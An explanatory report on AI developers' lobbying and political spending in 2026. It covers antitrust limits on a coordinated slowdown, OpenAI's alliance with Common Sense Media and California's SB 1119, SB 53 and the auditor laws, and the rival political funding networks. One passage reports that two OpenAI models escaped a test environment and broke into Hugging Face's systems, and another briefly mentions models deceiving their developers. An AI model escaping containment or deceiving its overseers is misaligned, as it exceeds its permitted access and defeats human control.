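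A safety motive might not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI, but a company's lawyers would hesitate to rely on this because losing could mean paying three times the damages.

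On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow the development of its most advanced systems. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four chatbot subscribers sued the four companies in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They argued that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

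The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. They object to "collective restraint", which they trace to a July statement in which senior employees of several developers asked the government to support a global slowdown. That statement looks like a weak part of their case, since the law protects asking the government to act. The replies to Amodei are more useful to them, but publicly agreeing with an essay falls short of committing to a schedule. The court would have to decide whether the executives had reached an agreement or merely expressed the same opinion.

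Amodei had foreseen the problem and, in the essay, asked the government to mediate safety talks between developers or at least permit them through a narrow waiver. Three days later, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver (Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). Two senators, the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Adam Schiff, had proposed a limited exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to take data. It would protect much of what the Frontier Model Forum does, but an agreement on the pace of development would go beyond sharing information.

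*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October AI companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The title refers to a remark by Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), who suspected the companies of using regulation and an exemption together to keep competitors out. Some smaller technology companies shared this worry, which the bootleggers-and-Baptists theory also raises about licensing.

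Current and former antitrust officials have generally doubted that an exemption is necessary, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. New guidance could give companies more certainty about the limits. As a precedent, the FTC and the Justice Department stated in 2014 that companies could usually share technical information about cyberattacks, as long as they left out prices, customers and business plans. Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance. They currently lack general guidance because the Biden administration withdrew the agencies' guidelines from 2000 on cooperation between competitors, and the agencies only began asking for views on a replacement in February 2026 (ITIF's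 *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission*, 2026).

Guidance would probably be enough for sharing jailbreaks or warnings about attacks. It is much less adequate for a joint slowdown, because it doesn't bind the courts, state attorneys general or private plaintiffs such as the four subscribers. As Felstead notes, a statute that required every developer to stop at a defined level of danger would largely remove the problem, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Developers could lobby for such a statute together, and civil society groups could join the debate over where to set the threshold.

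## What did OpenAI's alliance with Common Sense Media change in California?

OpenAI's alliance with Common Sense Media is the best documented partnership between an AI developer and a civil society organisation. In January 2026, the alliance produced a joint ballot initiative on chatbots and children. It never reached voters, but in September California adopted a law on the same subject, SB 1119, which both organisations supported. The legislature published detailed analyses of the bill, so outsiders can compare what the partners agreed in private with what legislators later passed.

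### The veto of AB 1064

In September 2025, California's legislature passed two bills on companion chatbots, AI systems that give human-like replies and can sustain a relationship with a user over many conversations. Some companies sell chatbots as friends or romantic partners, but general products such as ChatGPT and Gemini can also meet the legal definition, so the largest developers had a stake in both bills.

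Common Sense Media sponsored AB 1064, a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of harmful conduct, such as encouraging self-harm or holding sexually explicit conversations. Common Sense Media's *Kids' Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064* lists more than two dozen organisations backing the bill, including a Californian paediatricians' association, Tech Oversight California and the AI safety campaign group Encode.

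Senator Steve Padilla's SB 243 was milder. It requires companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and remind the user every three hours to take a break. Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* that several industry groups opposed both bills at first, then backed SB 243 as the alternative after winning concessions. Early versions of SB 243 also required independent audits, but legislators removed that requirement after hearing from the industry.

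On 13 October Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064. In his veto message, quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026), he supported the aim of AB 1064 but feared that it would amount to a total ban on chatbots for minors. This concern was plausible because a general chatbot can produce almost any text if a user is persistent enough. A cautious company might decide that it could never prove its product "not foreseeably capable" of harm, and so exclude children. Bauer-Kahan answered that companies should make chatbots safe before releasing them to children. Newsom promised to work with legislators on a new bill in 2026.

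Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed the veto on a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" by large technology companies. The Los Angeles Times' *California backs down on AI laws so more tech leaders don't flee* (2025) reported that the companies warned politicians they might leave the state, and that TechNet ran social media advertisements urging the public to ask for a veto. Newsom's reasons resembled the industry's arguments, but this doesn't show whether lobbyists persuaded him or he already agreed with them.

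### Two rival initiatives

Common Sense Media first said it would bring a stronger bill back to the legislature, and by November it was also planning a ballot initiative. The proposed California Kids AI Safety Act would have barred minors from using chatbots capable of erotic or sexually explicit talk and banned student smartphones in schools. It would also have given harmed families a private right of action, allowing them to sue under the new law instead of leaving enforcement to officials.

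OpenAI filed a competing initiative in December. It largely repeated SB 243, including the suicide protocol and the reminders every three hours, so passing it would have changed little. Its main effect might have been to keep Common Sense Media's stricter initiative from becoming law. CalMatters reported that under both texts, only the measure with more "yes" votes would take effect. If 58% of voters had approved Common Sense Media's measure and 60% had approved OpenAI's, Common Sense Media's would have failed despite winning a majority. Critics accused OpenAI of trying to block stronger protections in this way.

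A contest would have been expensive for both sides. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other companies spent $200 million on a successful California ballot initiative about gig workers, and a children's charity could not expect to match a campaign of that size. OpenAI was facing several ballot proposals at once. One would have let a state commission slow or stop development of AI models it suspected of posing catastrophic risks. Two others targeted non-profits that restructure as for-profit companies, as OpenAI had done.

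### The January merger

On 9 January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media dropped their separate initiatives and announced the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. They had already worked together on AI guidelines and educational materials. Common Sense Media wrote the new text, according to its own announcement, but the terms show that both sides made concessions.

OpenAI accepted much more than existing law required. According to Common Sense Media (2026), the measure would have made companies use technology to tell children from adults, assess risks annually and undergo independent safety audits. It would also have banned advertising targeted at children, required parental controls and stopped chatbots from simulating romantic relationships with minors or creating emotional dependence.

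Common Sense Media gave up the smartphone ban, the ban on minors using chatbots capable of erotic conversations, and the private right of action. Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* reported that the merged measure relied on the attorney general and financial penalties instead. The last two concessions were valuable to OpenAI. Families were already suing it over suicides, and a new right to sue could have brought more cases. OpenAI was also planning to allow erotic conversations for adults, and a ban based on what a chatbot is capable of might have kept minors off ChatGPT entirely, even if OpenAI blocked such conversations on their accounts.

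James Steyer, who founded and runs Common Sense Media, argued that a single measure was better than confusing voters with two. He said he would pursue every avenue, and he presented the deal as a way to get most of what he wanted. Steyer told reporters that in an ideal world the legislature would quickly pass a similar package and save the partners the cost of a campaign, and that he expected such a package "very soon". On this view, the initiative was partly a threat to legislators, because if they did nothing, voters might adopt a law that the legislature could not easily change.

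OpenAI openly valued Common Sense Media's credibility with parents, and the deal also offered the company a measure that other states might copy. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said he hoped the measure would become a model elsewhere. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI pledged $10 million to the campaign, according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily*.

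News reports disagree about how many signatures the partners needed. CalMatters gives 874,641, correcting an earlier figure, while LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* gives 546,651. The higher number is California's requirement for an initiative that amends the state constitution, which is 8% of the votes cast in the last election for governor. The lower number is the 5% required for an initiative that creates an ordinary law. Californians cast about 10.9 million votes for governor in 2022.

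CalMatters had obtained the text and described it as a constitutional amendment, so the higher figure is probably right for the version filed in January. California lets proponents revise an initiative soon after filing it, so the partners could have changed the measure's legal form afterwards, but neither outlet mentions such a change.

### The objections

Padilla called the merger a significant breakthrough but thought legislators should handle the issue. He argued that a constitutional amendment would be very hard to revise and that legislative hearings would let the public comment.

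Other advocates were much more critical. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED), a project of the good-government group California Common Cause, and Tech Oversight California wrote to legislators that the measure would exempt AI companies from some of the state's existing consumer protections. They also objected that its focus on "severe harms" left out emotional distress and the psychological effects of unsuitable content. Many of the reported cases involve chatbots that encouraged emotional dependence or isolation, so a definition that missed these effects would have left a serious gap.

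John Bennett, CITED's director, also criticised how Steyer had negotiated. Common Sense Media had been lobbying alongside other children's and consumer groups, but it made the deal with OpenAI without them. Bennett told KQED he was also puzzled by the tactics, because advocates usually propose a very strong initiative and use it to bargain with the legislature, whereas this one was already a compromise. He said changing the measure later would take a two-thirds vote of the legislature, which could leave California with weak rules as chatbots improved. If the measure did amend the constitution, voters would also have to approve any changes.

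The Washington-based Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) objected to OpenAI writing the rules at all. In mid-March it joined a coalition of child safety, civil society and technology policy groups that asked the company to withdraw the initiative. EPIC (2026) noted that at least seven families had sued OpenAI over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations. The coalition concluded in its letter that "a company with this record does not get to write the rules". EPIC also offered legislators an alternative, its own model bill on chatbots.

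Better drafting could have resolved CITED's objection to the definition of harm, but no redraft would have satisfied EPIC. EPIC's argument is harder to apply consistently, because companies help draft many laws and legislators often need their technical knowledge. Company involvement is more worrying in a ballot measure, since voters can only accept or reject the text. In a legislature, opponents can propose amendments, and the company's wording may be changed.

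Steyer's case depended on whether Newsom was likely to veto any strong bill. If he was, a well-funded initiative with most of the protections was a good bargain, although it still had to qualify for the ballot and win the vote. But Newsom had promised to develop a new bill, and Steyer was expecting one. The critics could therefore reasonably argue that Common Sense Media had conceded too much before legislators had begun to negotiate.

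In February, Common Sense Media met groups that opposed the initiative. The partners then put it on hold and turned to the legislature. EPIC and its allies wrote their letter a month later because the initiative could still return.

### A coalition that did not name its funder

OpenAI continued the campaign through the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition, a political action committee that only OpenAI had funded as of April 2026. In March the coalition asked child safety groups to endorse a list of general policy principles. Its messages and website did not mention OpenAI, according to a San Francisco Standard investigation reported by Gizmodo. An unnamed non-profit leader told the Standard that discovering the connection left "a very grimy feeling" and that the coalition's emails had been "pretty misleading".

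Futurism reported that at least two organisations withdrew their support. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, declined to join. His refusal shows that the omission mattered to at least some of the groups the coalition approached. They might have accepted every principle on the list and still not wanted to publicly support an OpenAI campaign.

Some of the emails also named Assembly members' offices as collaborators. The software company Mysterium VPN, which summarised the same investigation on its blog, says members told the newspaper they had not discussed any bill with the coalition. If this second-hand account is accurate, the emails exaggerated the campaign's political support as well as hiding its funding.

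OpenAI's role was not completely secret, since it had announced its support for the initiative in January under almost the same name. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence* records that a local television station reported the company "joining forces" with the coalition. A group that searched for the coalition's name could probably have found the link. But "joining" is misleading when the company pays for everything, and a busy charity has little reason to investigate an email about child safety.

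The episode fits the usual meaning of astroturfing, which is presenting a company-funded campaign as independent public support. It also threatened the credibility OpenAI wanted from the alliance, because legislators will discount an endorsement from a children's group if they learn the group did not know whose proposal it was endorsing.

Gizmodo suggested a further motive, noting that Sam Altman also heads a company that offers age verification. There is little evidence for this. The law that California eventually passed builds on age signals that parents set up on a child's phone or computer, and those signals do not require Altman's other company.

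### From initiative to Adam's Law

Padilla was carrying SB 1119 through the Senate by April, while Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks had a parallel bill in the Assembly. CITED, Encode and Mothers Against Media Addiction supported SB 1119 from the start. Trade associations opposed it. The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego, which wanted a stronger law, also opposed it at first, but by July was offering to support the bill if legislators amended it. The Senate passed SB 1119 by 39 votes to none.

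The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026) lists every organisation that had taken a position on the bill by 1 July. Common Sense Media is listed as a supporter, but neither OpenAI nor the coalition it funded is listed. Two other supporters, Encode and Children Now, urged legislators to strengthen the bill. Children Now wrote that the earlier initiative had contained "numerous loopholes" and serious limits on enforcement.

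OpenAI was nevertheless negotiating in private. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, worked with the bill's three authors and that the talks occasionally became heated. OpenAI said it had explained how its latest models worked and that ChatGPT differed from social media because it has no endless feed and most teenagers use it for specific projects. This was a change of approach, as the company had argued a year earlier that state AI laws would confuse and burden the industry.

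A spokesperson for OpenAI said that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon had been "equally involved". If so, OpenAI's access to legislators did not come from its alliance with Common Sense Media. The spokesperson had an interest in spreading responsibility for the result, but legislators are unlikely to have refused to meet the other companies.

Forlini also wrote, only partly correctly, that Anthropic had negotiated its way out of the law because it doesn't allow users under 18. Anthropic avoids most of the law's requirements, but it still has to meet those on age checks. The National Law Review explains that every operator must determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children, and that an operator that bans children must also publish a description of how it checks.

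The Assembly passed SB 1119 on 31 August (LegiScan's *CA SB1119*, 2026). As the bill went to the governor, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI was happy to support it and believed it would set the standard for AI youth safety. Newsom signed it on 10 September. Legislators had named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents are suing OpenAI. His mother, Maria Raine, spoke at the press conference for the signing, and OpenAI and Pinterest publicly endorsed the law the same day (Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer*).

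| Provision | Vetoed bill and original initiatives | Merged initiative | SB 1119 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families' right to sue | In Common Sense Media's initiative | None; the attorney general enforces | Yes, for actual harm from breaches of certain provisions |
| Age assurance | OpenAI's initiative largely followed SB 243, which protects users known to be minors | Companies estimate users' ages | Companies check ages or treat every user as a child |
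| Independent audits | Legislators had removed them from SB 243 | Yes, with reports to the attorney general | Every two years, from 2029 |
| Sexual or manipulative chatbots | AB 1064 and Common Sense Media's initiative kept minors away from chatbots capable of sexual talk | Safeguards against sexual content, simulated romance and emotional dependence | Reasonable measures against similar conduct, and against excessive flattery |
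| Definition of harm | AB 1064 listed harmful conduct, such as encouraging self-harm | "Severe" harm, which critics thought excluded emotional distress | Includes serious emotional harm |
| Later amendment | Simple majority for AB 1064; harder for both initiatives | At least two-thirds of the legislature | Simple majority |

The bill changed considerably between July and September. The July version required annual audits and risk assessments. The final law requires audits every two years, and risk assessments before a company releases a new or substantially modified chatbot. Trade associations had complained about the cost of the annual requirements, but Oakland Privacy, which wanted a stronger bill in other respects, had also suggested auditing every two years. The law exempts operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its audit rules until 2032, which should please the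 startups that had objected.

Families' right to sue also became narrower. They can sue over failures in crisis protocols, default settings, parental controls and the measures against harmful conduct, but not over a missing audit or risk assessment. Financial harm must exceed $1,000 per child. The July version allowed punitive damages, but the National Law Review does not list them among the final law's remedies.

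Advocates won changes too. The July version lacked the merged initiative's explicit ban on simulated romance. The Children's Advocacy Institute, Parent Collective and a teachers' union asked for clearer rules on simulated intimacy or friendship. The final law requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming a special relationship with the child or encouraging the child to rely on them for emotional support. TechNet failed to remove the default limits of one hour of continuous use and two hours a day, which will apply from July 2027 unless a parent changes them.

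### Where the provisions came from

The Assembly committee wrote that SB 1119 and its companion bill were meant to build on the framework in the merged initiative, while the Senate Judiciary Committee wrote that the bills came out of stakeholder meetings that both houses held in response to the veto. Both accounts can be true, because the people in those meetings would have known about the initiative.

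The initiative closely resembles the law. Both combine age assurance, risk assessments, audits, parental controls, limits on advertising and rules on manipulative conversation. But most of these ideas are older than the alliance. Legislators had put independent audits in early versions of SB 243, and a 2025 law by Wicks had already created the system of age signals that SB 1119 uses. The alliance can take credit for assembling the package, and perhaps for bringing back the audits.

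OpenAI's public endorsement of independent audits in January may have mattered more than the drafting, because it made it hard for the company to tell legislators in July that audits were unworkable. TechNet made that argument and lost. No negotiator has said publicly that OpenAI's earlier position affected the outcome, so the effect of its endorsement remains a plausible guess.

The critics have a good claim to credit for California adopting the rules through legislation rather than a ballot initiative. The partners shelved the initiative after meeting them, and as a result legislators can amend the law by a simple majority. But Steyer had also preferred a quick legislative deal, and Padilla had asked for one on the day of the merger, so the critics were pushing for a route that several powerful people already favoured.

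CITED and its allies have a weaker claim to credit for the right to sue and the broader definition of harm. They had objected to the narrow definition, and SB 1119 covered severe emotional harm by April. But legislators had already included a right to sue in SB 243, and Bauer-Kahan and Padilla would probably have wanted one in the new bill anyway. Neither provision came from the alliance. OpenAI had secured an initiative without a right to sue and ended up endorsing a law that contains one.

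Newsom's influence is clearest in the law's basic standard. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering children chatbots that were foreseeably capable of harm. Under SB 1119, companies must take reasonable measures to prevent harm, so a company can comply even if its chatbot occasionally fails. This change addresses the objection in Newsom's veto message almost exactly. The merged initiative had also replaced AB 1064's approach with safeguards, but the governor would have insisted on something similar anyway.

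Lawsuits and public anger probably explain why nearly everyone wanted a law by 2026. In December 2025, a month before the merger, 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies about chatbots that groomed children, encouraged violence or supported suicide. They asked for independent audits, child safety assessments and public records of incidents, all of which appear in some form in SB 1119. The Raine family's lawsuit had also changed OpenAI's products. Soon after the suit, the company announced that parents could link their accounts to their teenagers' accounts, switch off features such as memory and receive alerts about acute distress. A law requiring similar controls would therefore cost OpenAI less than a company without them.

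In August 2026, Meta settled a multistate lawsuit for up to $17 billion and agreed to time limits and muted notifications for teenagers. SB 1119 had contained comparable defaults since the spring, so they can't have come from the settlement, but the settlement may have made them easier for the industry to accept.

California would probably have passed a chatbot law for children in 2026 without the alliance, given the governor's promise, the lawsuits and the unanimous Senate vote. The alliance most likely made the law broader than a modest extension of SB 243 and reduced OpenAI's opposition to it. By July New York had passed a chatbot bill that built on the language of AB 1064, and the Children's Advocacy Institute wanted California to follow that bill instead. Newsom's veto of AB 1064 makes it doubtful that he would have signed the same text.

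The return of private lawsuits suggests that Common Sense Media conceded more in January than it needed to. But Steyer had to decide before SB 1119 had taken shape, while a well-funded rival initiative was heading for the same ballot. The concession did little harm in the end, because the initiative never became law.

### Google's work in other states

Google took a more direct approach to chatbot bills elsewhere. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* examined bills introduced in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska in early 2026. All six closely resembled a law that Oregon had just passed, but had changes that favoured companies. Google publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative proposed changes to the bill's text at a hearing in Hawaii.

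Except for Georgia's, the bills all exempted chatbots that are part of another service, which could have excluded some of Google's and Meta's products. The bills also limited lawsuits, and the strictest limits left all enforcement to the state attorney general. Jai Jaisimha, a co-founder of the Transparency Coalition, warned that attorneys general often lack the staff and budget to enforce such laws.

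The bills differed in when their rules for children applied. Hawaii's required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user was a minor, and Arizona's covered only minors who held an account. A company could therefore avoid the rules for a child who used a free chatbot without registering. The Chamber of Progress, whose members include Google and OpenAI, argued that Hawaii's wording could push companies to check everyone's age and collect more personal data.

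The similar wording suggests that someone coordinated the bills, but it doesn't prove that Google wrote them. Neither Google nor the sponsors answered Transformer's questions about Google's role. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress said he had seen no model bill, but that Google was consistent about what it wanted when it worked with legislators on individual provisions.

These bills gave families less than California's merged initiative would have, because they generally had no age assurance or independent audits to make up for the limits on lawsuits. Google could also pursue them without making concessions to a children's group. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance, who was promoting an alternative in Hawaii, feared that legislators would pass such a bill, believe they had solved the problem and move on.

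## How do developers work with advocacy and election groups on frontier AI laws?

Developers mostly wanted the same things from chatbot bills but have openly disagreed about laws on frontier models. In 2025 Anthropic joined advocacy groups in backing California's SB 53, while OpenAI asked the governor to accept other commitments instead. In 2026 the disagreement extended to elections, where two networks of political groups, one partly funded by Anthropic and the other by OpenAI's president, together spent more than $115 million.

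### SB 53

Governor Newsom had vetoed a broader frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in 2024. He objected that it set strict standards by model size without adequately considering whether anyone was using the models in high-risk settings (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). He then asked a group of academics and industry experts for advice, and they recommended a "trust but verify" approach. In July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener, who had also written the vetoed bill, amended SB 53 to follow their advice. The advocacy groups Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project co-sponsored SB 53 (Encode AI, 2025).

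SB 53 requires frontier developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping human control. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers.

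On 8 September 2025 Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse SB 53, according to KQED. Anthropic (2025) argued that competition could tempt developers to cut back on safety work and disclosure, and that the bill would hold them all to practices many already followed. The company would have preferred a federal law but didn't want to wait for one. It also thought developers should have to publish more detail about their tests.

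Anthropic joined a campaign that others had built. When Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September, Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) credited Wiener and the three groups with leading years of advocacy. By then, legislators had cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They had also dropped a requirement for annual independent audits. There is no public evidence that Anthropic asked for any of these changes.

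The endorsement was probably still useful to the sponsors. In this case the developer was the unlikely ally, and its support gave the advocacy groups credibility because the developer would itself have to obey the law.

OpenAI instead sought an alternative way to comply with California's rules. Four weeks before Anthropic's endorsement, Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, asked Newsom to treat frontier developers as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. He did not name SB 53. He fairly pointed out that federal agencies can run tests involving classified information, which a state can't. But OpenAI had already said it would sign the European code and was already working with the federal agency, so under this proposal it could have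 met California's requirements through its existing commitments.

A year later OpenAI wanted the law to be stricter. In July 2026 two of its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing company. OpenAI disclosed the incident, although California's rules did not require it to. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that on 21 August the company asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Under the proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents and improve cybersecurity throughout development.

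OpenAI defined the incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This definition fits the Hugging Face attack well, but it would not obviously cover a model that deceived its own developer without affecting anyone else's systems.

In September, Lehane listed SB 53 among the state laws OpenAI "has supported" (*The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, 2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that the company had lobbied against it in 2025 (*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). If both accounts are correct, OpenAI began supporting the law only after failing to stop it.

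### Rules for independent evaluators

The audits that legislators had cut from SB 53 returned in weaker form in 2026. On 9 September Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a state system for certifying organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. Anthropic supported both laws, according to an Associated Press report in Education Week.

Both laws regulate auditors but don't require developers to hire one. From 2029, only registered auditors may check whether an AI company's internal controls comply with state law. An auditor may not review its own earlier work or take an assignment if a financial interest would compromise its judgement. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, an audit can help a company limit its legal liability, which gives developers some reason to pay for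 one voluntarily.

The investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows why independence rules matter. According to a news item on the California State Senate website, METR, the non-profit evaluator, conducted it using about $400,000 worth of free OpenAI credits and a model from the same family as those that had carried out the attack. METR therefore depended on the company it was investigating, though it may still have reached the right conclusions.

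The group Fathom sponsored SB 813. Encode offered to support the bill if the legislature could appoint some members of a proposed standards commission, and the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to give the legislature two appointments (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026)). The bill changed again before it passed, so this is better evidence that Encode had access than that it shaped the final law.

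Trade associations opposed the bills. The Business Software Alliance warned that California would create its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that a seven-person commission could understand AI in every industry, a reasonable objection to the version it reviewed. But the Chamber, TechNet and two other associations had earlier complained that AI auditing lacked professional standards and oversight of auditors, which the two bills were meant to provide.

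OpenAI endorsed both bills on 9 September, the day Newsom signed them, so its endorsement came too late to change the text and had almost no chance of influencing his decision. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the bills it was now backing, and said it had reconsidered because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. OpenAI's earlier support for an Illinois bill, SB 315, is better evidence of a change of policy. By July, both OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly backed the bill, which requires large frontier developers to hire independent auditors every year.

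On 18 September, Newsom ordered officials to implement parts of the California laws about a year early. He also asked experts how to strengthen the state's AI safety laws. The measures under consideration include stationing independent evaluators inside frontier companies.

### Anthropic and Public First Action

In February 2026 Anthropic went beyond endorsing bills and gave $20 million to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that two former members of Congress had launched a few months earlier. The group campaigns for transparency rules, limits on AI chip exports, and regulation aimed at AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also opposes federal laws that would override state AI laws, unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards of its own. Anthropic (2026) said that vast resources were already flowing to political organisations that opposed these aims.

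Anthropic gave another $20 million on 21 July. By then it wanted more than transparency, arguing that governments should be able to verify developers' safety claims, fine them, and ultimately slow or block the release of models that could cause a catastrophe (Anthropic, 2026).

Public First Action is tied to three super PACs: one for Republicans, one for Democrats and one that supports both (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)). In April, Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed that Anthropic had barred the group from spending its donation on federal elections. Many journalists had assumed in February that the money would pay for the super PACs' advertisements. Neither organisation mentioned the restriction for two months, and Anthropic disclosed it only after Transformer asked whether the donation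 complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors.

Transformer argued that the confusion had probably helped Public First. Politicians who favoured regulation could believe that a rich company would defend them at election time, and other donors had reason to take the group seriously. Anthropic also benefited, because it appeared to rival Leading the Future without paying for any campaign advertisements. There is no evidence that either organisation planned this, but neither corrected the mistake.

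The restriction also only partly separates Anthropic from elections. Lawyers usually read the tax rules as requiring a 501(c)(4) to spend less than half its money on electioneering. If Public First Action spends Anthropic's $40 million on public education, it can spend nearly $40 million from other donors on elections and stay below half. The distinction between public education and electioneering is not always clear, either. One of the group's advertisements praised Representative Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey and urged voters to call him about AI safeguards. Because it didn't tell them how to vote, it would not necessarily count as political activity.

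Individuals at Anthropic faced no such restriction. Dario Amodei gave $1 million to Public First's election effort, and several employees together gave $2.15 million in one quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*.

### Leading the Future and OpenAI

Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, copied the strategy of Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake had raised an enormous sum for the 2024 elections and used it to support friendly candidates in both parties and punish unfriendly ones. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes both groups as a new type of super PAC devoted to one industry's regulatory interests.

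Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, and his wife, Anna, gave Leading the Future $25 million. Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, which is also an investor in OpenAI, gave a combined $50 million. Leading the Future opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", and an affiliated non-profit, Build American AI, runs advertisements asking Congress to replace state rules with a national standard (Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026)).

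OpenAI itself has not given to Leading the Future. In February Lehane told staff that the company would not fund political action committees or 501(c)(4)s, explaining to CNN that it wanted to keep control of its political spending (Hadas Gold's *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*). OpenAI set out its position publicly on 1 June in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), which states that the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity, that OpenAI does not direct the group and cannot see into its operations, and that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI".

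No public evidence contradicts the claim that OpenAI doesn't direct Leading the Future, and OpenAI employees' donations support the idea that staff give as individuals. Pho and Waldron (2026) found in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* that the company's biggest employee donors gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Alex Bores, a congressional candidate whom Leading the Future was trying to defeat, and to groups supporting him.

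Other parts of the statement are harder to accept. OpenAI criticised astroturfing and wrote that, unlike many technology companies, it had not funded political action committees to shape the public narrative around AI. Yet as of April it was the only funder of the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition, a California political action committee whose emails to child safety groups did not mention the company. OpenAI may have meant only committees that support candidates, but it didn't say so.

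Critics also argue that Brockman's money undercuts OpenAI's public calls for regulation. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, a political group formed to oppose Leading the Future, told Reuters that some industry leaders "pay lip service to regulation" because they know it is popular. The conflict is sharpest in New York, where OpenAI lists the state's RAISE Act among the frontier safety laws it has supported, but Leading the Future spent $8 million to keep Bores, who wrote that law, out of Congress. A legislator considering a similar bill could reasonably give the spending more weight than the endorsement.

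Brockman's view may be less contradictory than this suggests, since he wrote in 2025 that "being pro-AI does not mean being anti-regulation". Someone can want federal safety rules and dislike state ones. But a company's president helps decide its policy, so outsiders can't separate his preferences from the company's as easily as they could with an engineer. Employees evidently also found the two hard to separate. Many of them protested after the campaign against Bores, and the Brockmans withdrew from a plan to give another $25 million, according to a Bloomberg report republished by NDTV Profit as *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

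### Who is trying to capture the regulators?

In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging the industry. In his account, Anthropic warns the public about dangerous AI, and legislators respond with expensive rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. This is a version of the bootleggers-and-Baptists theory, with safety groups as the Baptists and Anthropic as the bootlegger.

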